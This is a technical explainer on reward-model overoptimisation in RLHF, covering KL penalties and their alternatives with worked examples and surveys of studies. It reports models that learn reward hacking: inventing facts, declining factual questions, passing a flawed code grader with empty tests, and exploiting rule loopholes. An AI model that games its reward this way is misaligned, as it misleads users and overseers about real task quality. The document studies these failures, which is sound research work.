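# KL regularisation and its alternatives for optimising against imperfect reward models

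## What goes wrong when a model is trained against an imperfect reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as giving helpful answers or writing good summaries. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, use them to fit a second model (the reward model) that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a language model pushed hard enough towards high scores starts to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly, and their real quality can fall while the scores keep rising.

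Developers therefore limit the optimisation, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the model drifts from the one that training began with. As alternatives, researchers have proposed other measures of drift, combinations of several reward models, caps on the score, and sampling rules that pick at random from the good responses instead of taking the best-scoring one. Which of these methods helps depends heavily on what kind of mistake the reward model makes.

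### Preferences, scores and policies

The raw material is preference data: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₂ to y₁ at

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

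Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. Because the probabilities depend only on the gaps, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. The fit is also fairly loose, as their reward models agreed with the human label on 66% to 71% of held-out pairs of summaries, depending on model size.

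The next step is policy optimisation. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every situation, and a language model is a policy if we count each whole response as an action. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) draws responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards those that score above average. Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses, and the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to it. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, calls this the most popular form of regularisation as of 2026. Some rewards instead come from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes these rewards as much less prone to exploitation, and many training recipes that use them leave out the KL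 penalty.

Training optimises a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designers want, which cannot be observed directly during training. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Crude overoptimisation is easy to spot, and Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and too many special characters as examples.

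Milder failures produce text that still reads well. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two equally accurate reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, neither of which verified facts. Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama-based reward model left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

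Fresh labels alone do not prevent overoptimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies trained against a reward model that predicted only a scalar score overoptimised it within 200 training steps in every round, even though the researchers updated the reward model between rounds.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's own. In traffic control, one of the paper's examples, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes given how people normally drive. But that correlation is weak evidence about driving that no human does, which optimisation may well produce.

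### Density ratio, KL divergence and best-of-n

Any measure of drift compares the trained policy π with the reference policy π_ref. The basic quantity is the density ratio, π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x): a ratio of 10 means that the trained policy gives the response ten times as often. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the responses that the trained policy produces:

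$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when π can produce a response that π_ref never would. Training with a KL penalty maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence, so each nat lowers the objective by β. Because the divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, it grows slowly as that ratio increases. Raising a response's probability a thousandfold adds 6.9 nats per unit of probability that π assigns to it, only three times the 2.3 nats for a tenfold rise.

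KL measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, and even a small move can do damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that already lies close to the starting point. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar case in a model for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 and accuracy on held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. The size of this drop is uncertain because it amounts to only 14 answers out of 84, but by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 0.43.

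Overoptimisation does not even need training. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, and a large n finds the reward model's mistakes just as training does. Its KL has a well-known formula. Order all responses by proxy reward, and let u be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies below a given response. The best of n independent draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so the response at position u comes out nuⁿ⁻¹ times as often as before. That is its density ratio, never more than n, and averaging its logarithm gives

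$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 4.5 for n = 256. Its derivation assumes that each response has a vanishingly small probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL, whereas earlier papers had used it as an equality. In their counterexample, the policy has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every n, while the formula grows without limit.

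### The gold reward model

Tracking the fall in true reward directly would require people to judge new responses at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout.

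The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with separate fitted constants a and b for each method. Under the best-of-n curve the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000, which makes it more than a description after the fact. Reinforcement learning used up far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so equal KL does not mean equal pressure when the methods differ. In their runs a KL penalty did roughly what stopping early would have done.

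Most later comparisons of methods for limiting overoptimisation use this protocol. A gold model can score every response in every run using only compute, and competing methods can be tested with the same labels and the same gold standard. Later studies use different models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, pairs proxies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with an 8-billion-parameter gold model or GPT-4.1 Nano. Wang and colleagues averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models and found that 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no counterpart in the gold score. Yet the gold score mostly levelled off, and in the main runs it never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which they attribute to the KL penalty in their training. Because the fall was so small, this barely counts as overoptimisation by the strict definition.

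The protocol also lets researchers vary the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did so with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Their theory, which treats the rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws, explains both terms. A policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so they can only identify the best response among that many. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of M, and moving the policy further adds risk but no expected gain. Doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring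 the number of comparisons.

A gold model only stands in for human judgement, and it can have flaws of its own. If it shares a flaw with the proxy, the experiment will count exploitation of that flaw as improvement. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models as a caveat, and Eisenstein and colleagues encountered the problem. Their larger evaluating model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and it detected less reward hacking than a separate language-model judge did. Results from this protocol are best read as comparisons between methods, and as somewhat optimistic about absolute safety.

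### Six kinds of trouble

The mildest error is noise peculiar to one reward model. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normal with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for lucky noise, but the true reward still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so they concluded that noise of this kind could not fully explain their results. Real reward models do make idiosyncratic errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, differing only in random seeds, and their accuracies on ordinary data were almost the same. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the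 time, on both summaries and dialogue.

Other mistakes are common to every reward model that learns from similar data. In the same experiments, about 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists. After training, about half the responses were lists for three of the five reward models and for the combination of all five. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Comparing the reward models' scores does not reveal these mistakes, because the models share them.

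A reward model can also give wildly wrong scores to outputs far from its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the model may keep rewarding length even when answers become absurdly long. Gao and colleagues thought this type of failure was mainly responsible for the decline in their curves. Because the problem comes entirely from distance from the data, a penalty on drift is a natural way to address it.

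Heavy-tailed error concerns how large the mistakes get and how often, even on the reference policy's own responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: a distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{s\to\infty} e^{ts}\,P(X>s) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

so that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential. Normal errors are light-tailed. With heavy tails a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and not from a good response with a bit of luck. The open reward models that they examined looked light-tailed, though they warn that future ones may not be.

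Some harm builds up over many steps. An agent can differ only slightly from the reference policy in each action and still reach situations that the reference policy never reaches. A penalty on individual actions may stay small even then, so Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions they visit over a whole episode.

Finally, the reference policy may already misbehave. In a mild example, Wang and colleagues' starting policies fabricated details in most tests before any reinforcement learning, and staying close to them preserves that behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a harder case, where the reference policy is a learned imitation of trustworthy people. A finite KL rules out only actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability, and an imitator that is uncertain what people would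 do in a new situation gives zero probability to very few.

### Errors that do no harm

A reward model's scores can be wrong without doing harm. Wahi gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant changes every score but not the ranking, so selecting by the proxy gives the same result as selecting by the true reward.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training. They study policy gradient, the family of algorithms to which PPO belongs, in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. In the simplest version, the weight on a response (its logit) grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds the policy's average. Two kinds of error are then harmless. If a response scores below the starting average,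 it generally gains no probability, so its exact score doesn't matter unless it was the best response. If a response is very improbable at the start, its wrong score barely affects the gradient.

That second result depends on how long training runs. For a given training time T, Shang and colleagues guarantee that the misjudged responses have little effect only if their starting probability is below a bound that shrinks exponentially in T. A hack rare enough to be harmless in a short run may therefore still take over if training continues.

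They also prove that an error in the proxy reward can help. If a mediocre response starts out much more probable than the best one, it can gain probability early, and training then stalls near it for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this stall. By contrast, a bad response with a middling score can slow training without causing reward hacking. Ordinary accuracy weights all these mistakes equally, which may be one reason it predicts the outcome of RLHF so poorly. A measure that corrects for this usually did better across 13 reward models, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4.

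### Where the brakes act

Some methods restrain optimisation by penalising the policy's distance from a reference policy, without changing the reward model's scores. These include the KL, chi-squared and occupancy-measure penalties. The KL penalty uses the average logarithm of the density ratio between the two policies, the chi-squared penalty uses the average ratio itself, and an occupancy-measure penalty compares behaviour over whole trajectories. None of them needs information about where the reward model is wrong, but they penalise good departures from the reference policy as much as bad ones.

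Other methods change the reward. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, an uncertainty penalty lowers uncertain scores, and clipping caps high ones. These methods can in principle distinguish between good and bad departures from the reference model, provided that the reward error is detectable, for example because the reward models disagree or a score is implausibly high.

A few methods change how responses are selected. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015), samples at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's responses. Softened forms of best-of-n favour the highest-scoring of n draws less strongly. Developers can also combine methods from different groups. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues trained with both reward model ensembles and a KL penalty, and found that the two complement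 each other.

### A problem with three responses

A toy problem makes it possible to compare all these devices by hand. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains one with three outputs, in which the worst has a reference probability of 0.02 and narrowly the highest proxy reward. A harsher version has a rarer hack and a much larger error:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
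|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hack | 0.001 | 5 | −5 |

The reference policy's average true reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.001 × (−5) = 0.095, and its average proxy reward is 0.105. The reward model is exactly right on 999 responses in 1,000. Under the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.57, so the score easily meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy.

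Early training would look healthy too. By the growth rule of Shang and colleagues, the logit of the good answer at first rises about 18 times as fast as that of the hack, because the good answer is a hundred times as common. But the hack still has the highest proxy reward. A policy that always gave the good answer would have a density ratio of 10 on that answer, a KL of 2.3 nats and a true reward of 1, compared with a ratio of 1,000, a KL of 6.9 nats and a true reward of −5 for a policy that always gave the hack.

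## What does the KL penalty do in practice?

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective usually spreads its probability over all three responses instead of reaching either of those extremes. A short calculation gives this policy exactly for any reward and any β.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

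Define a new policy by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then dividing by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of the reward in J and the reference policy cancels, leaving

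$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. Lambert calls π\* the reward-tilted reference, and the operation is often called exponential tilting.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters in this formula. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

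Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between responses with equal rewards. This matters when a program marks answers right or wrong. If the program mistakenly accepts one wrong answer, that answer and the correct one both earn a reward of 1. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the optimal policy then produces the two in the same proportion as the reference policy did, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore does not change the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

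### The three-response example

At β = 1 the multipliers for the ordinary answer, the good answer and the hack are 1, e ≈ 2.7 and e⁵ ≈ 148. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.899, 0.272 and 0.148, which sum to 1.319. After renormalising, the hack has a probability of 11%, up from 0.1%, and the true reward is 0.206 − 5 × 0.1125 = −0.36. The same steps give the other rows:

| β | Good answer | Hack | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
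|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.133 | 0.106 |
| 3.2 | 13.1% | 0.5% | 0.009 | 0.154 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.210 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 20.6% | 11.2% | 0.49 | 0.769 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 93.1% | 6.2 | 4.69 | −4.62 |

The best setting, near β = 3.2, yields a true reward of about 0.108. That is 0.013 higher than the reference policy's, while a policy that always gave the good answer would score 0.905 higher than the reference. Below β ≈ 1.96, training makes the model worse than the reference policy, and below about 1.34 the true reward is negative. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to find the best β or to detect the decline in true reward.

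No choice of β can do better, because β only sets how far the policy moves. The hack's multiplier is always the fifth power of the good answer's, so the hack grows by a larger factor at every strength. At the best setting, the hack's probability rises 4.6-fold, while the good answer's rises 1.3-fold. The good answer gains more in absolute terms only because it was much more common to begin with.

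### Why the charge grows slowly

The KL penalty is 4.6β larger for a policy that always hacks than for one that always gives the good answer, but the hacking policy also gets 4 more points of proxy reward. For any β below 0.87, the penalised objective is therefore higher for the hacking policy.

The KL penalty for a policy that always gives one response is β ln(1/p), where p is that response's probability under the reference policy. Making a hack ten times rarer under the reference policy adds 2.3β to the penalty. At β = 0.5 that is 1.15 points, so the added protection disappears if the reward model overrates the rarer hack by another 1.15 points. A thousandfold difference in rarity takes about 3.5 points to cancel. How often a reward model makes errors that large depends on the tails of its error distribution, and for some heavy-tailed errors there is a proof that no β helps.

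### From the formula to a training run

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives the reward model's score at the end of the response and a penalty of β(log π − log π_ref) at each token. To compute the penalty, the developer runs a frozen copy of the reference model on every sampled response.

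In the first work to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training. As Lambert recounts, they picked a target KL, then raised β when the measured KL was too high and lowered it when it was too low, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at the same KL and could be compared. Most developers now use a small fixed β. The training library open-instruct, for example, uses 0.05. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, but periodically resetting the reference policy worked better than either.

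Two papers that report the same β may have applied rather different penalties, because the KL has to be estimated from samples and there are several ways to do it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems for 150 steps with β fixed at 0.1, varying only the estimator and where it entered the algorithm. One configuration added a low-variance estimate of the KL directly to the loss, which biases the gradient. It did worse than every configuration with an unbiased gradient, on both the training task and other tasks.

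### Early stopping by another name

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in 2022, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They repeated the training run at several penalty strengths and plotted the gold score against the KL. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty strength. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL on the same curve, which a developer could also reach by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold, and they left it out of all their other runs.

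The tilting formula suggests why. An idealised training rule with no penalty multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr) at each step and renormalises, where η is the step size. After T steps the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(ηTr), which is the optimum of the penalised objective with β = 1/(ηT). Under this rule, stopping early therefore gives the same policy as adding a KL penalty. PPO follows the rule only loosely, so experiments have to test how well the two match in real training.

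Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit made the KL from the starting policy grow much more slowly and, for reasons Gao and colleagues could not explain, seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty did.

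### Newer tests of penalty strength

The result has held up with newer models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict its 0-to-9 scores without reasoning first. This judge's agreement with the gold standard was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the judge with no KL penalty and with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies hacked the judge in a similar way, and the penalty did not improve their gold-standard scores.

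Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rescales their scores to a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, a weight of 0.1 penalises each nat of drift by only about a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. So the sweep shows that the weights in common use did not help, but it does not show what a much larger one would have done. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also found little benefit in training environments whose rules contained loopholes, where a KL penalty only marginally changed the models' search for those loopholes.

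In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems using a grader with a known flaw. The grader gave full marks whenever the model's own test function ran without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution. The model never exploited this flaw before training. After ordinary GRPO training, it did so in 42% to 55% of its responses, depending on which of four system prompts it was given, and even a prompt that forbade hacking did not stop it. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the hacking rate was 0% under all four prompts.

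The model had also learned very little. Its accuracy under each prompt stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 40.7%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty. The unpenalised runs varied by about 6 points, so the exact size of this shortfall is uncertain, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. They got better results when the model practised coding under one system prompt and they applied the penalty, at the same weight, to its responses under a different, default prompt. Hacking stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy under the training prompt reached 44.2%.

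A weight of 0.05 stopped the hacking in one experiment and had no visible effect in the other. Differences in reward scale and length of training may partly explain this. Another likely reason is that the coding exploit was absent from the untrained model's responses, and reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. A penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point may prevent the first few successes that training would then reinforce. The model does not need to discover exploits that are close to ordinary writing, such as flattering the judge, in this way.

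*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) reported the same dilemma earlier, after training small models to combine N numbers to reach a target K. When a program checked the answer, training needed no KL penalty and performance kept improving. With a learned reward model, performance rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. A strong penalty hindered learning, and a weak one did not prevent the fall.

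### When staying close preserves the mistakes

Li and colleagues found a further drawback in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing among the 100 two-digit strings. The checking program accepted the right answer and a planted wrong one. Before training, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

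They varied how many problems shared the same planted error. When each wrong string passed on only one problem, training without a penalty nearly eliminated the hack, even though the program rewarded it, and accuracy reached 0.978. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when a string is rejected on 63 of them, the model also becomes less likely to give it on the 64th. Raising β to 0.3 returned the policy to the tilted optimum, restored the original share of wrong answers among the accepted ones, and cut accuracy to 0.821.

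The formula accounts for most of that drop. If about 13% of accepted answers must remain wrong, accuracy cannot exceed roughly 0.87. The rest comes from problems the model could hardly solve at the start. At β = 0.3, an accepted answer's weight is multiplied by e^(1/0.3) ≈ 28 before normalisation, which raises an initial probability of 1% to only about 22%.

When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, no problem reduced its probability, and at some learning rates training greatly increased it. Returning to the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers would then be an improvement. The penalty helps if the starting model's mix is better than the one training would reach, and hurts if it is worse. Li and colleagues planted the errors and used a tiny model, so whether large language models behave the same way remains to be tested.

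### What happens without a reference policy

Dropping the reference policy altogether shows what it contributes. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The optimum has the same form as before, except that the reference probability is gone:

$$\pi(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

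where α is the strength of the bonus. This amounts to tilting a reference policy that gives every response the same probability, so a hack gets no discount for being rare. In the three-response example with α = 1, the hack has a probability of 98% and the true reward is −4.86, against −0.36 for a KL penalty of the same strength. Strengthening the bonus does not rescue the result. In the limit the policy picks among the three responses at random, for a true reward of −1.33.

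The experiments used Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, training was stable at all three sizes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models overoptimised at that rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at learning rates ten and twenty times lower, at all six bonus strengths tried, and never beat its starting model. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a lower learning rate, but it improved just as much without the bonus.

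Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens once the policy starts to drift. Under a KL penalty, the penalty on a response grows as it becomes much more common than it was under the reference policy, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus gives extra reward to any response that is improbable under the current policy, including strange ones, so nothing pulls the policy back towards sensible text. Limiting each update very tightly did not fix this for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each configuration ran with only one random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model fared worst may be partly due to chance, but the collapse across all six strengths is harder to explain that way.

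### What the penalty buys

The KL penalty remains popular for good reasons, even though it looks weak in the tests above. It needs few extra resources because the developer already has the reference model and needs only its token probabilities, with no new labels or second reward model.

The KL penalty also keeps the text fluent, but it is much less effective at preventing persuasive nonsense. The penalty adds up over tokens, so it is very large for gibberish. A policy that always produced the same 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one in a million, would incur a KL of about 1,400 nats. The penalty is far smaller for a well-written false claim, because the reference policy would have produced most of its words anyway.

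A small KL also comes with a guarantee that holds for any kind of reward error. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses Pinsker's inequality for this purpose. For responses to one prompt, it says that the probability of any set of responses changes by at most

$$\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/2}.$$

With a KL of 0.02 nats, no kind of bad response can become more than 10 percentage points more common. If the best and worst true rewards differ by R, the average true reward can fall by at most R times the same bound. But by 2 nats the bound on the change in probability is 1, which rules nothing out. The limit on lost reward is also only useful when R is small, and a single catastrophic response can make R enormous.

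### Preference training and verifiable rewards

How developers use the penalty now depends mainly on where the reward comes from. In preference training, a small KL penalty is still the standard choice. Preference reward models remain easy to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing, the reward model's score rose continuously while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. It also notes that verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer, can be optimised for much longer.

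With verifiable rewards, the penalty's drawbacks are more noticeable. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a KL weight of 0.001 left the model's ability intact, while a weight of 0.1 lowered performance by more than five percentage points compared with no penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's own group found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, and the final recipe set β to zero.

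*The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that even without the penalty, algorithms like PPO bound the KL of each small update by clipping probability ratios. Over a long run, however, many updates in the same direction can add up. According to Lambert, developers of agents now worry more about the mismatch between the policy that generated the training data and the slightly newer one being updated. This mismatch destabilises training on long tasks with dozens of turns, so recent recipes discard tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. Discarding these tokens helps keep training stable, but it does not hold the model near its original behaviour.

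Many rewards fall between the two cases. *GUI-Libra* rewards an agent for choosing the same action as a human demonstration. A match is reliable evidence of a good action, but a mismatch may be an error or another valid way to do the task. *GUI-Libra* keeps the KL penalty because this reward is only partly trustworthy.

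## When can a KL penalty fail however it is tuned?

For some kinds of reward error, no value of β stops the proxy reward from rising without limit while the true reward stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and proved that it can happen when the error is heavy-tailed. Even without heavy tails, a reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on the reference policy's responses and still mislead a KL-penalised policy. A KL penalty towards a reference policy that merely imitates trustworthy people also allows behaviour that those people would never show.

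### A huge reward for a tiny divergence

The KL divergence weights each log-ratio by how often the trained policy gives the response, so outrageous behaviour costs very little if it is rare. Suppose that the reference policy's average proxy reward is zero, and that it has a probability of 10⁻¹² of producing a response with a proxy reward above 10⁶. A new policy raises that probability to 10⁻⁴ and scales everything else down slightly to make room. The average proxy reward rises by about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁶ = 100, or more, and the divergence is

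$$10^{-4}\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-12}}+(1-10^{-4})\ln(1-10^{-4})\approx 0.0018-0.0001=0.0017\text{ nats}.$$

Even with β = 1,000, the penalty is only 1.7. The new policy behaves like the reference policy 9,999 times in 10,000, so its true reward hardly changes unless the rare responses are catastrophic.

A β above roughly 57,000 would outweigh this particular gain, but with a heavy tail there is always a better bargain further out. Say that the chance of a reward above s is 1/s², which agrees with the figures above at s = 10⁶. Raising that chance to 100/s always adds at least 100 to the average reward, and the cost shrinks as s grows:

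| Threshold s | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000022 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000027 |

With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above s is e⁻ˢ, the same move requires a KL divergence of about 100 nats, however large s is. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the mean reward by 100 requires at least 5,000 nats.

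The general proof follows the same steps. A policy can add c to the average reward by raising the probability of rewards above s to c/s, which gives a KL divergence of at most about (c/s) × log(1/P(X > s)). By the definition of a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > s)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of s as s grows, so the KL goes to zero. This holds for every c, and Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can implement such a policy token by token. They also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's value as the KL goes to zero. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL and almost no gain in true reward.

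The tilting formula also fails here, because its normalising total Z is infinite for every β, so no policy is optimal. The low-KL failures are only one family of policies that achieve a very high value of the objective. Kwa and colleagues think real training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, which might let the true reward rise as well. Their theorem means that a small KL is no evidence of safety when the error is heavy-tailed, but it does not predict which policy training will find.

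They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a fixed target, where a policy can trade off the quality of its ordinary responses, the frequency of its hacks and the severity of each hack. To make its hacks more severe without raising the KL, it must either hack less often or let the quality of its ordinary responses fall. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it far less than hacking less often does. They therefore expect the true reward to end up near the reference level, though this is an argument from a toy model and not a theorem.

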